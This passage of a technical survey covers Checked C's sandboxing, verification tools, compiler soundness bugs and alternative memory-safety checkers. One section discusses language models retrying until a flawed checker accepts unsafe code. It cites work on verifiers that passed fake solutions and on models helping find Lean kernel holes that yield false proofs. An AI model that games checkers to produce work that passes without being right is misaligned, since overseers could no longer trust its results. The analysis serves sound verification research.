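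3. A tool called CheckMate splits the source code in two. In the main program, it makes `process_req1` call the copy in the sandbox, so existing calls don't have to change.
4. An ordinary C compiler for WebAssembly compiles the sandboxed half, and an extended Checked C compiler compiles the rest.

A malicious index can now damage only data in the sandbox. The sandboxed code could still attempt an indirect attack by returning an address in the main program's memory for the main program to write to. The range test before each use of a tainted pointer blocks this attack, because such an address lies outside the sandbox.

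Sandboxed code sometimes needs to call a function in the main program, for example to check a user's password. CheckedCBox gives the sandboxed code a number instead of the function's address. The number stands for a small intermediate function, which converts any pointers and makes the real call. The function in the main program can take only tainted pointers as parameters, so it doesn't reveal where checked data is.

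If `make_id` ran in the sandbox, its buffer would be there too, so the last eight letters would overwrite something else in the sandbox and `balance` would still be 100. But the range test only checks that an address is somewhere in the sandbox, so sandboxed functions can still corrupt each other's data. The main program also has to treat whatever they return as potentially wrong.

### What the sandbox costs

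Li and colleagues first timed individual operations and compared them with ordinary C:

| Operation | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Calling an empty function in the sandbox and returning | About 400% |
| Accessing memory from inside the sandbox | 156.6% |
| Accessing the sandbox from the main program through a tainted pointer | 34% |

How much a whole program slows down depends on how often it does these things. The file server ProFTPD slowed down by less than 4.2%, but its sandbox held only data, not code. Two other servers, MicroHTTPD and uftpd, also slowed down little, because they entered the sandbox only for particular requests. tiny-bignum and Parsons, a library that reads JSON files, slowed down a lot because both called sandboxed functions inside loops.

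Part of this slowdown comes from the extra tests rather than WebAssembly. With the tests but no sandbox, tiny-bignum was still 54.7% slower. The compiler added the tests after optimising, so it couldn't remove the unnecessary ones. The researchers planned to change that.

Dividing up a program took about three and a half hours on average. ProFTPD took one hour and needed annotations on six pointers, while two programs that convert PNG images took eight hours and needed 248. The researchers spent about 80% of the time running the type checker, which stopped at the first error, so they might have to run it once for every pointer.

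The researchers also put four known vulnerabilities back into the programs and tried to trigger them, and CheckedCBox stopped all four. However, they had not added Checked C annotations to the main part of any program with one of these vulnerabilities. Only tiny-bignum and Parsons combined a sandbox with fully annotated code, and neither had a known vulnerability to test. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sandbox contains an overflow, but the evidence that the combination protects checked code comes from the design and the proof.

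### What CheckedCBox still takes on trust

CheckedCBox only works for code that compiles for the sandbox, and the researchers chose servers for which this took little effort. The developer also has to write the taint annotations by hand. A language model might be able to help, since the type checker reports missing ones.

A more serious limit is that the developer decides what goes into the sandbox. The paper suggests saving time by sandboxing only high-risk functions and leaving other ordinary code in the main program. That may be a sensible compromise for a server, but an overflow in the remaining ordinary code can still corrupt checked data. The developer must therefore know in advance which functions are dangerous, which is difficult if an untrusted writer produced them.

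CheckedCBox also adds a label, `_TLIB`, that the compiler accepts without checking. Putting it on a library function relaxes the type checks on all the arguments in calls to that function. The paper's example is `strncat`, which appends up to a given number of characters from one string to another. The developer labels it `_TLIB` so that the main program can call it directly on a string in the sandbox, and adds a handwritten test before the call to check that the source string is in the sandbox. The example doesn't test whether the destination has room for the extra characters. Li and colleagues warn that developers who use the label need to watch for leaked addresses. An untrusted writer could use the label much like an assumed cast.

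### Verifying the unchecked function

Another approach is to leave the ordinary function where it is and check that it follows its interface. *Toward Verification of Unchecked Codes in Checked C* (Nejati, 2019) describes two tools for this, developed at Microsoft and added to the Checked C compiler's code.

The first, SimpleBounds, extends Clang's static analyser, which looks for bugs by following possible paths through a program. For each array access, it asks a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, whether

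index < low or index ≥ high

is possible. Take an ordinary function with a parameter `a` whose interface is `count(n)`. If the function writes to `a[n / 2]`, the solver finds no value of `n` that breaks the bounds. If it writes to `a[n + n]`, the solver finds one immediately, such as `n = 1`.

SimpleBounds can miss bugs in loops. Nejati illustrates this with two functions that write outside an array of `n` elements. One counts up from 0 to `n` and writes out of bounds only on its last pass, while the other counts down from `n + 1` and does so on its first. A tool that follows only a few passes would probably catch the bug in the function that counts down and miss the one in the function that counts up. SimpleBounds can therefore find bugs, but if it reports none, the function may still be unsafe.

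The second tool can deal with loops. It uses SeaHorn, a program verifier that works on LLVM's intermediate code. The modified Checked C compiler adds the same bounds conditions to ordinary pointers that it would add to checked ones, and SeaHorn tries to prove that none of them can fail. To do so, it looks for an invariant, Inv, that meets three requirements:

- Init ⇒ Inv: it holds at the start.
- Inv(X) ∧ Tr(X, X′) ⇒ Inv(X′): if it holds in state X and the program moves to state X′, it still holds.
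- Inv ⇒ ¬Bad: it rules out every out-of-bounds access.

For a loop that reads `a[i]` while `i` runs from 0 to `n - 1`, the invariant before each read is 0 ≤ i < n. It holds on the first pass if `n` is positive, and the loop condition preserves it. If the loop reads `a[i + 1]` instead, as in Nejati's example, the last pass reads element `n`. No invariant can rule out that read, so SeaHorn should report that a path to the error exists.

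The same method would reject `make_id` with the interface `count(8)`, because the loop reaches `i = 8`. When a proof succeeds, the interface has been verified, and it no longer matters who wrote it. But the proof adds SeaHorn and the part of the compiler that works out the bounds to the trusted base. According to Nejati, the result is sound only if that part of the compiler is.

Both tools' proofs also assume that the caller passes an `n` greater than zero, but the interface `count(n)` doesn't require this. With `n = 0`, the write to `a[n / 2]` that SimpleBounds accepts as safe goes to element 0 of an empty array. To rule this out, someone would have to make sure that every caller passes a positive number.

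Nejati's method requires every function that the ordinary code calls to have its own interface. Those functions need proofs too, and so do the functions they call. The chain of calls usually reaches a library whose source code the developer doesn't have, and the developer can only assume that the library satisfies its interface.

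## Does the real compiler live up to the proof?

A soundness bug is a mistake in a checker that makes it accept a program it should reject. The blame theorem rules out such bugs in the typing rules of CoreChkC, but the Checked C compiler implements similar rules in software and has had several. Some of them let a program go out of bounds even though it has no unchecked code, assumed casts or wrong interfaces.

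### Random programs that are almost right

Li and colleagues looked for such bugs by giving the same random programs to their 2022 model and to the compiler. To generate the programs, they ran the typing rules backwards. Suppose the generator needs an expression of type `int`. It picks a rule that can produce an integer, such as the rule for reading through a pointer. The expression then has the form `*e`, where `e` is a pointer to an integer, so the generator next picks a rule that can produce `e`. It repeats this up to a depth limit.

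Programs generated this way hardly ever tested bounds widening. To test it, a program has to create a string, store a nonzero value in it and then branch on that value, and random choices almost never produced these steps in the right order. The researchers noticed this in their statistics and added a rule that creates strings with contents.

To get programs that the compiler should reject, the researchers also loosened single conditions in the rules, which produced programs that were only slightly ill-typed. Random nonsense would have been little use because a compiler is unlikely to get it wrong. A tool then translated the programs into Checked C, and the researchers compared which ones the model and the compiler accepted, and what the accepted programs returned.

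The compiler accepted this program, which the model rejected:

```c
_Array_ptr<char> fun(void) : count(3) {
    _Array_ptr<char> x : count(3) = calloc(3, sizeof(char));
    return x + 3;
}

int main(void) {
    *(fun()) = 0;
    return 0;
}
```

The annotation on `fun` declares that it returns a pointer to three characters. The function allocates three characters but returns a pointer three places past the start. If the array occupies addresses 500 to 502, the function returns 503, and the annotation allows the caller to use 503 to 505. The inferred bounds cover only 500 to 502. The compiler should have reported an error, because an assignment or return can't widen a pointer's bounds.

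When `main` writes through the pointer, the program tests at run time whether 503 ≤ 503 < 506. The test succeeds, so the program writes the zero into the byte after the array.

The compiler correctly rejected the program when the array had one or two elements. Someone testing by hand could easily have tried one of those sizes and concluded that the check worked. The developers have since fixed the bug.

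Li and colleagues also found disagreements where the compiler was too strict. It rejected a program that used C's `?:` operator to choose between two pointers because it failed to recognize that they had the same type, a problem already listed as issue 1008 in the compiler's GitHub repository. A correct function for joining two strings compiled but always stopped at run time. It called `strlen` on the destination, after which the compiler treated the length of the text as the size of the buffer, so a later dynamic cast back to the full size failed. Neither problem can make memory unsafe.

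The tests covered only features in the model, so they left out bounds-safe interfaces. *RIOT-POLICE* (2020) describes adding Checked C to RIOT, an operating system for small devices. In a few months of work, its developers found eight compiler bugs, almost all related to bounds-safe interfaces. Four were crashes, which the Checked C developers fixed. These crashes were inconvenient but couldn't let unsafe code through, because a compiler that crashes produces no program.

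### Out-of-bounds access in fully checked code

Static variables were also missing from the model. In C, a `static` variable inside a function keeps its value from one call to the next, while parameters get new values each time. Issue 1080, which mattmccutchen-cci reported, combines the two. With the names changed, the function is:

```c
int last(_Array_ptr<int> a : count(len), int len) {
    static _Array_ptr<int> saved : count(len) = 0;
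    if (a != 0)
        saved = a;
    return saved[len - 1];
}
```

The main program has an array `x` with one element and makes two calls. The first, `last(x, 1)`, stores `x` in `saved` and returns its only element. The second is `last(0, 123456789)`. Here `a` is null, so `saved` still points to `x`, but its bounds are now `count(123456789)`. The program tests whether

saved ≤ saved + 123,456,788 < saved + 123,456,789,

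which is true, and tries to read an integer almost 494 million bytes past the array. It crashes, but with a smaller number the function could return whatever is stored at that distance from `x`. Anyone who controls `len` could use it to read nearby memory.

The mistake is to let the bounds of `saved` depend on `len`, because `saved` outlives `len`. Each step still looks reasonable by itself. When the program assigns `a` to `saved`, both have the bounds `count(len)` with the same `len`, so the comparison succeeds.

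Issue 1101, by the same user, is about strings. This slightly adapted version is again entirely in a checked region:

```c
void mark(_Nt_array_ptr<long> s : count(k), long k) {
    if (s[k]) {
        s[k] = 123456789;
        mark(s, k + 1);
    }
}

void update(_Array_ptr<long> data : count(len), long len) {
    long text _Nt_checked[1];
    mark(text, 0);
    data[len - 1]++;
}
```

`text` has room only for a terminator. If the writer initialises such an array, the compiler requires the initial contents to include the terminator. But it lets the writer leave the array uninitialised, as here, and then `text` contains whatever was in that memory before.

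If that isn't zero, `mark` treats the string as continuing. Bounds widening allows it to overwrite the element with 123,456,789 and check the next one, and it continues through the neighbouring memory until it finds a zero. If `len` is 1 and `mark` reaches `len` before finding a zero, `len` becomes 123,456,789. The last line of `update` then accesses element 123,456,788 of a one-element array. The run-time test passes because the bounds of `data` also depend on `len`. The original program by mattmccutchen-cci crashed at the corresponding line, though the result depends on how a system arranges its memory.

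The original program compiled with one warning, which the user attributed to an unrelated bug. A compiler that treated warnings as errors would have rejected the program only by luck, because the program would compile without any message once that bug was fixed.

The smallest example is a single declaration. mattmccutchen-cci, in *Checked-pointer local variable can be initialized with itself (unsound)*, issue 1194, satisfies the rule that a checked pointer needs an initial value with

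```c
_Ptr<char> p = p;
```

The pointer keeps whatever address was there, and since the program tests a `_Ptr` only for null, the next write through it can go to any address. The user found this through a typo. Clang warns about it when run with `-Wall`.

In issue 639, *Invalid bounds declaration allowed in checked scope*, Machiry reports a function that receives a pointer `p` with bounds `count(2)`, adds 32 to it and reads `p[0]`. The declared range moves with the pointer, so the run-time test succeeds. The compiler should have rejected the addition. Early versions of the compiler didn't check such assignments, which may explain this report.

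Issues 639, 1080 and 1101 were all open in copies of the tracker from June 2025. A November 2025 copy of Ecosyste.ms' *checkedc/checkedc-llvm-project issues and pull requests* still listed the self-initialised pointer as open, along with two other reports whose titles end in "(unsound)". Those two reports concern bounds that depend on a global variable. In one, a function call can invalidate the bounds of a local variable. In the other, the compiler reports no error when the program assigns to a global variable that determines the bounds of another global variable. An open report doesn't prove that the newest release has the bug, because someone may have fixed it without closing the report. But the compiler has had so little recent work that it would be unwise to assume a fix.

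Four of these six reports are about a bound that changes while the memory behind it stays the same. Variables never change in the models, so the proofs don't cover this case. The other two involve uninitialised local variables, which the models don't have either. None of the six contradicts the blame theorem, but they show that "fully checked" guarantees less for a file that the compiler accepted than for a program in CoreChkC.

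### What acceptance shows after many attempts

Few programmers would write `_Ptr<char> p = p;` on purpose or make the bounds of a static pointer depend on a parameter, so these holes add little risk to code from a careful person. The risk is greater with a language model that keeps trying until the compiler accepts its program, because it can hit a hole without looking for one.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability s of being safe and accepted, and a probability u of being unsafe and accepted. The compiler rejects the rest, and the model tries again. If the attempts are independent, the share of accepted programs that are unsafe is

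u / (s + u).

The figures below are invented for illustration. They keep u at 0.1% and make the task harder from row to row:

| Safe and accepted (s) | Unsafe and accepted (u) | Average attempts until acceptance | Unsafe share of accepted programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 1.7 | 0.17% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 91 | 9% |
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% |

The compiler has the same chance of accepting an unsafe attempt in every row, and only how common good answers are changes. About one accepted program in 600 is unsafe on the easy task, compared with one in eleven on the hard task. The last row is a task with no good answer, such as annotating a function without changing its parameters when the array length appears nowhere. An attempt at that task can be accepted only through a hole in the compiler, and a model that makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of finding one.

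With a sound checker, u is zero and so is every figure in the last column. Retrying then takes time but doesn't reduce safety. Mohammed and colleagues' plan, in which someone tries again when a bad guess fails the check, depends on this.

Rejecting harmless code lowers s in the formula, which increases the share of accepted programs that are unsafe. Checked C's difficulties with simple arithmetic therefore do some harm when the compiler also has soundness bugs, because each time the compiler rejects a safe program, the model has another chance to write an unsafe one that gets accepted.

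The problem is also worse when attempts are not independent. A model usually sees the error messages and edits the code to get rid of them, which steers it towards whatever the compiler accepts. The open reports on GitHub contain short working examples, and a model may have read them in training or be able to look them up.

Nobody seems to have measured s and u for Checked C, but researchers have seen the same effect with weaker verifiers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) studied models that wrote small programs until one passed a set of unit tests. The more attempts a model needed, the more often the passing program was wrong. The models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, leaving harder tasks on which a false success was more likely. Each attempt was independent, so later attempts at a task were no worse than earlier ones. When the researchers assigned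 a penalty to wrong programs, further attempts soon did more harm than good.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives a similar formula for mathematical problems. If a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate ε, a fraction α of the answers are right and a fraction ρ pass, then the chance that a passing answer is wrong is

(1 − α)ε / ρ.

This is the same calculation, with u written as (1 − α)ε and s + u as ρ. The researchers also had human experts re-examine answers that had passed, and found that a larger share were wrong when the model had needed more attempts. Language models used as judges underestimated the problem.

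### Work that passes without being right

These experiments do not require the model to have bad intent, which is hard to establish anyway. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit that found 28 defects in verifiers, the programs that graded coding agents' work. The verifier rejected correct work in 24 cases and accepted incorrect work in two. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

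One of the two false acceptances involved a program for simulating fluid flow. The verifier didn't recompute the result from the program's output, and the researchers showed that a minimal program could pass without doing the real work. They found that the three strongest models had submitted proper solvers of 477 to 1,560 lines, but a passing score didn't distinguish these from a fake, so the researchers stopped counting the scores as evidence of ability.

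That case is a useful comparison for Checked C because the agents' good behaviour made the soundness bug easy to miss. If honest writers happen not to use such a bug, a long record of accepted programs that caused no trouble is weak evidence of how the checker would handle a different writer's code.

It also matters whether a model can find a hole in the type checker when it searches for one, on its own or at its user's request. By summer 2026, models could find holes even in proof checkers.

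### False proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its kernel, a small program, checks each finished proof, so users don't have to trust the much larger software that helped them write it. Lean files can also contain metaprograms, which construct definitions and proofs while Lean processes the file, so an untrusted writer has a lot of freedom.

On 22 July 2026 Lean's developers released a fix for a soundness bug in its kernel. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin found the bug with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel could make the kernel accept a proof of False, from which any statement can be proved. Such metaprograms already had cruder ways to cheat, and the bug didn't affect comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

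The next bug was worse. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers. It had no visible gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it was false. The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types defined in terms of themselves through another type. The kernel skipped a check on parameters that a definition never used. Lean's notes for the next release (2026) state that the bug could be exploited even with comparator.

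The false proof also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in another language. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes the developers' explanation that nanoda did make the check that Lean's kernel skipped, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug. The proof put an expression that this version would accept into the position that Lean's kernel didn't check. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

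The postmortem shows that people with a current model can find an input that defeats two checkers at once, which random testing would have been extremely unlikely to produce. It doesn't show that the model cheated on its own initiative while a user wanted an honest proof.

In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a very short, invalid proof that Lean displayed as correct. The company had found the bug with GPT-5.6 while experimenting with a code review tool. The kernel was sound this time, but a low-level function that extracts substrings had an error, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A small kernel limits how much code can produce a false proof, but a user who goes by the check marks on the screen also relies on the code around the kernel.

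### Old bugs in the Rust compiler

Rust is closer to Checked C, since its type checker is also part of a large compiler and exists to prevent memory errors. *Rust's Type Checker Implementation Is Unsound* (Sim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) collects 30 soundness issues that users reported between January 2022 and September 2025. Eleven of them can cause memory errors. Most of the others are inconsistencies that don't endanger memory, where the compiler accepts one piece of code and rejects a nearly identical one.

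One issue needs only a few lines of ordinary Rust:

```rust
fn foo<'a>(v: &'a i32, u: &'static &'a i32) -> &'static i32 { v }

fn bar<'a>(v: &'a i32) -> &'static i32 {
    let f: fn(&'a i32, _) -> &'static i32 = foo;
    f(v, &&0)
}
```

A reference in Rust has a lifetime, the period during which it is valid. Here `'a` stands for some lifetime and `'static` for the whole run of the program. The function `foo` may return `v` as `'static` because the type of its second parameter is allowed only if `'a` lasts that long. When `bar` stores `foo` in a function pointer, the compiler no longer enforces this requirement. `bar` can then take a reference to a short-lived number and return it as `'static`. If the program uses that reference after the number is gone, it reads invalid memory.

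This bug, reported in 2015, was still unfixed in version 1.93.0, the latest release when Sim and colleagues did their tests. By then, the compiler's developers had fixed 18 of the 30 issues, including seven of the eleven that threaten memory safety.

On average, an issue had existed for 1,291 days before anyone reported it, and the longest took 3,552 days. Sim and colleagues explain that these bugs need unusual combinations of features and that compilation succeeds silently, so nobody notices them. The Checked C examples fit this explanation. Existing formal models of Rust's borrowing rules also have a similar gap, because they leave out implied bounds, the kind of unwritten requirement in `foo`. Seven of the Rust issues involve implied bounds, and all seven can cause memory errors.

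Rust has 30 reports partly because it has far more users and developers than Checked C to find problems. The six Checked C reports above, several of them from one user, are probably a less complete list.

### Smaller, second and verified checkers

A smaller checker is easier to read and has fewer places for a bug. The core of Necula's proof checker was a couple of pages long, and Lean's kernel follows the same idea. When Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short example and reported it, the Lean developers had a fix ready within an hour. Checked C has no such kernel. The code that compares bounds, applies the widening rules and inserts run-time tests is all part of Clang, and a short annotation such as `count(n)` leaves all the reasoning to the compiler. To separate out a small checker, someone would have to make the compiler output its reasoning in a form that another program could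 verify.

A second checker helps if it fails on different inputs from the first. In the 1% row of the table, the unsafe share would fall from 9% to about 0.01% if a second checker accepted every safe program and only one in 1,000 of the unsafe ones that the first lets through. This assumes that the two checkers have independent bugs. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, shared the nested-type bug because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel. Kumar's proof gives reason to doubt the assumption even for nanoda, which was written separately, because a writer who searches can combine one bug from each checker. The current version of nanoda would have caught the proof. The Lean project recommends keeping nanoda up to date and plans to support more independent kernels.

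The executable model of Li and colleagues is a second checker for part of Checked C, and it caught the `x + 3` bug, but it can't process real C programs. An easier second check is to run the accepted program under a tool that detects memory errors. Sim and colleagues ran the code from the eleven dangerous Rust issues under two such tools, AddressSanitizer and Miri, and each detected all eleven errors. AddressSanitizer also works on C. But these tools detect only errors that occur during the run. To expose issue 1080, a test would have to call `last` with a null pointer and too large a number, after an earlier call had stored a real array.

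The most thorough remedy is a verified compiler such as CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that it translates programs correctly. Li and colleagues suggested adding Checked C's features to CompCert or to VeLLVM, a formal model of LLVM's intermediate code. A proof that covered the type checker as well as the translation would remove most of the gap between the theorem and the compiler. Users would still have to trust the description of the language and the proof assistant that checked the proof. Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that substantial engineering work remained. Judging by the reports about static and global variables, the formal rules would probably need the most extension there.

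## What can an accepted program still get wrong, and which checkers cover more?

Even a Checked C compiler with no bugs would enforce only spatial memory safety. A program can stay within bounds and still give an attacker control, charge a customer the wrong amount or stop when people need it. Other checkers rule out some of these faults, but they require more from the writer, and the most powerful ones depend on someone correctly specifying what the program should do.

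### Faults within the bounds

The first kind of fault is the use of memory after the program has freed it:

```c
free(session);
session->is_admin = 1;
```

`session` still holds the old address. By the time the second line runs, the program may have reused that memory for another user's session, in which case the line makes that user an administrator. A bounds test can't detect this because it checks only whether an address is within a range, not what the memory is now used for.

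Use after free can also defeat the bounds tests. The `struct message` from an earlier section holds an array called `text` and its length, `len`. If a program frees one of these structures and reuses the memory as a buffer for network data, whoever sends the data can choose `len`, and a test made through the old pointer will allow almost any index. So a fully checked program that frees memory can still access memory out of bounds. This doesn't contradict the blame theorem, because CoreChkC programs can't free memory.

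Arithmetic can go wrong without touching memory at all:

```c
unsigned int total = price * quantity;
charge(customer, total);
```

An `unsigned int` usually has 32 bits, so results wrap round to zero at 4,294,967,296. If the price is 65,536 cents and the customer orders 65,537 items, the total wraps round to 65,536 cents, the price of one item.

The next two lines run in different threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time:

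```c
balance = balance + 10;   // thread 1
balance = balance + 20;   // thread 2
```

If `balance` starts at 100 and two threads add 10 and 20 to it, it should end at 130. But if both threads read 100 before either writes, this data race leaves it at 110 or 120. Races can also cause out-of-bounds accesses, since Checked C takes bounds from the program's variables. If one thread has put a shorter array in `text` but hasn't yet updated `len`, another thread's bounds check can use the new address with the old length and allow an access past the end of the array.

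Some code does exactly what the writer wrote, and the writer was wrong:

```c
if (age < 18)
    allow_purchase(user);
```

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how the software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. This helps a reviewer, but a search that finds no logic bugs doesn't show that the program has none.

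The last example is a fault that bounds checking turns into a different one:

```c
int i = read_number(request);
reply(table[i]);
```

If `table` has 100 elements and a request sets `i` to 5,000, an ordinary C program might send back a piece of its memory. A Checked C program stops instead, which takes the service down for everyone, and an attacker can repeat the request after each restart. The writer should have checked `i` and returned an error if it was out of range, but the compiler doesn't require that.

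In *Eliminating Entire Classes of Memory Safety Vulnerabilities in C and C++*, a talk about Apple's work, Coughlin (2025) divides memory safety into five parts: initialisation, bounds, lifetime, type casts and threads. Apple deals with much of the initialisation problem by having the compiler fill local variables with zeros in hundreds of millions of lines of code. Zero is the wrong starting value about 20% of the time, but it is predictable. Zero-filling would have made the uninitialised string in Checked C's issue 1101 harmless, because the string would have begun with its terminator. Coughlin had no strong ideas for making threads safe in C or C++ and recommended using a thread-safe language.

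### Flaws in model-written code

How much spatial safety helps depends on which of these faults models produce. *Broken by Default* (2026) examined code that seven models wrote when prompted with security-sensitive tasks. The last column below is inferred from what bounds checking can do and is not from the study.

| Subject of the prompt | Average share of vulnerable answers | Would bounds checking help? |
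|---|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% | Only if the result affects a memory access |
| Memory allocation | 67% | Often |
| Input handling, such as database queries, file paths and shell commands | 56% | No |
| Authentication | 44% | No |
| Cryptography | 25% | No |

All seven models produced this line or something like it:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

On a 32-bit system, if `n` is 1,073,741,825, the multiplication wraps round to 4 and `malloc` allocates four bytes. The program then has room for one integer but treats it as room for over a billion. Bounds checking can stop the second write if it uses the size of the memory actually allocated, but it would not catch the same overflow in a price calculation.

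These rates come from tasks that programmers also get wrong, so they overstate how often ordinary code is vulnerable. *LLM-CSEC* (2025), which looked only at C and C++, found vulnerabilities in 5% to 35% of the files, depending on the set-up. Writes outside a buffer were a recurring problem. In real repositories, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found 10.04 automated scanner warnings per thousand lines of AI-generated code, compared with 13.56 for human code. In C, however, the AI-generated code had more warnings.

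Outside C, the common flaws in AI-written code are mostly ones that no bounds checker addresses. Improper input validation was the most frequent weakness in *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026), which covered four languages. In one of its comparisons, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) counted 13,419 places where code from an OpenAI model could let an attacker run shell commands, against 2,243 in human code. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents proposed to software projects and found that 36.2% of the flaws were inefficient text-matching patterns. An attacker can make a service unavailable by sending text that takes a very long time to match against such a pattern, and this requires no invalid memory access.

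In model-written C, bounds checking addresses a large and dangerous group of flaws, but not those in input handling, passwords or cryptography. More flaws probably remain than these studies counted, because scanners detect only known patterns and miss errors such as a reversed age check.

### Checkers that could take Checked C's place

The table compares Checked C with six alternatives. In each, the writer can make statements that the checker accepts without proof.

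| Checker | Property | What the writer supplies | What the checker takes on trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked C | Spatial safety | Bounds annotations | Unchecked blocks, assumed casts, interfaces on ordinary functions | Little sign of maintenance |
| `-fbounds-safety` | Spatial safety | Bounds annotations, mostly on function parameters and structure members | `__unsafe_indexable` pointers and conversions from them, annotations on unconverted libraries | In production at Apple, incomplete in mainline Clang in April |
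| Rust | Spatial and temporal safety, no data races | A program in Rust, with some lifetime annotations | `unsafe` blocks, code in other languages | In wide use |
| CN | Spatial and temporal safety, plus anything else the annotations state | Conditions before and after each function, loop invariants for proofs | Functions marked `trusted`, descriptions of library functions | Research tool for part of C |
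| Dafny | What the specification states | A program in Dafny, a specification, loop invariants and hints | `assume` statements, axioms, external code | Mature, with compilers to several common languages |
| Verus | What the specification states, plus Rust's guarantees | A program in a subset of Rust, a specification, invariants and hints | `assume` statements, functions marked `external_body` | Under active development |
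| Lean | Any theorem about a program or a model of it | Definitions, a theorem and a proof | Extra axioms, proofs left open with `sorry`, the match between model and program | In wide use for mathematics, increasingly for software |

### Apple's -fbounds-safety

The Clang compiler option `-fbounds-safety` is the most similar tool to Checked C. Its pointer annotation `__counted_by(n)` corresponds to `count(n)` in Checked C. *Adopting -fbounds-safety in practice* (Olsson and Stefanski, 2025) describes two rules that address weaknesses in Checked C.

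One concerns comparisons that the compiler can't settle. By default, a local pointer variable holds three addresses: its current position and the lower and upper ends of its range. The program therefore has bounds to test against when it passes the pointer on. In their example, a function with an array of 42 integers makes the call `foo(array, n)`, where `foo` needs `n` elements, and the compiler inserts a test that

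0 ≤ n ≤ 42.

Checked C would print a warning and insert no check unless the writer asked for a dynamic cast. Under Apple's rule, the `relay` program from an earlier section, which read five elements past the end of its array, should stop at the call to `sum`, because `m + 5` is more than `m`. The faulty call to `malloc` above should also do no damage, because `buf` would carry the bounds of the four bytes that `malloc` supplied, and the program would stop when it tried to use the second element.

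These wide pointers take three times the space of ordinary pointers and are incompatible with existing compiled code. So by default the compiler uses them only for local variables and treats an unannotated pointer parameter as pointing to a single object.

The other rule covers bounds that change. Clang's *Implementation plans for -fbounds-safety* explains that the program must update a pointer and its count side by side, with nothing in between that could have other effects:

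```c
sbuf->buf = (int *)malloc(sizeof(int) * nelems);
sbuf->count = nelems;
```

If the writer deletes the second line, the compiler reports an error. Most of the unsound Checked C programs in the previous section depended on a bound that changed while the memory stayed the same, which this rule is meant to catch. The rule doesn't help with threads, since another thread can still run between the two lines.

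The option also lets code bypass its checks. An `__unsafe_indexable` pointer behaves like an ordinary C pointer, and a built-in function can convert it to a safe one. Pointers in system library headers are `__unsafe_indexable` by default, and Olsson and Stefanski suggest including third-party libraries the same way to avoid errors. A developer can also annotate only a library's header and leave the library's code unsafe. The annotation then has the same weakness as a bounds-safe interface on an ordinary function in Checked C.

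Apple has adopted `-fbounds-safety` in millions of lines of production C, including code for secure start-up, parts of the operating system's kernel, and software that reads image and audio files. Adoption took about an hour per 2,000 lines. At that rate, adopting it in vsftpd, the server that Mohammed and colleagues converted to Checked C, would take a little over seven hours. In Apple's 2023 measurements, `-fbounds-safety` slowed programs from Olden and Ptrdist by 5.1% on average and 29% at worst. Audio software slowed by only about 1%. The Checked C figure of 8.6% came from the same two suites, but with an older compiler.

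The option has been slower to arrive outside Apple. In 2025, the full implementation was available in the Swift language project's public fork of Clang. Medhane (2026), in *[APINotes][BoundsSafety] Upstream API notes format for bounds-safety function parameters*, an April 2026 change to mainline Clang, noted that `__counted_by` did not yet work there in function signatures, where a function like `fill` needs it. The option also doesn't support C++.

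Coughlin considers the effort of adoption the biggest limit on such tools, because a compiler can check an annotation locally but finding it requires looking at the whole program. Coughlin proposes a tool that infers annotations by combining summaries of every file. MSA uses a language model to infer annotations for Checked C, and the two kinds of annotation are similar enough that a model could probably write Coughlin's too.

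### Rust and CN

Rust excludes use after free and data races by restricting who may use a value and when. Each value has one owner, and while one part of a program can change the value, no other part can access it. The use-after-free example looks like this in Rust:

```rust
drop(session);
session.is_admin = true;
```

`drop` takes ownership of the session and frees it, so the compiler rejects the second line. The same restriction prevents two threads from both updating an ordinary `balance`, so the writer has to use a lock or a special type that makes each update indivisible.

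A Rust program can still have the other faults. With the usual settings for a finished program, an overflow in `price * quantity` wraps around silently. An index of 5,000 in a table of 100 stops the thread or the program. Rust also has `unsafe` blocks, in which the writer can use raw pointers and call C functions but is responsible for using them safely.

The larger obstacle to using Rust for existing C code is translating it. Byrnes and Dodds point out that rule-based translators produce Rust full of unsafe code, while language models produce more natural Rust with no guarantee that it behaves like the original. Adding Checked C annotations leaves most of the program unchanged, so a reviewer has fewer changes to check.

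CN brings ownership to C through annotations. This function adds one to a number:

```c
void bump(unsigned int *p)
/*@ requires take P = RW<unsigned int>(p);
    ensures  take Q = RW<unsigned int>(p);
             Q == P + 1u32; @*/
{
    *p = *p + 1;
}
```

The `requires` line makes the caller hand over permission to read and write the integer at `p`, whose value is named `P`. The first `ensures` line makes the function return this permission. CN would reject a version of `bump` that freed the memory, because it would no longer have the permission to return. These two lines cover memory safety, and the last line specifies what the function computes. Without that last line, CN would also accept a function that added two.

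Models can write CN's memory annotations for short functions, as o3 did almost every time in CNnotator's tests. CN's own limits are a bigger problem for real programs. It doesn't support some C types, such as unions, and lacks descriptions of many standard library functions. Byrnes and Dodds add that some safe functions have no valid CN annotation, so even a writer that makes no mistakes can fail.

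### Dafny, Verus and Lean
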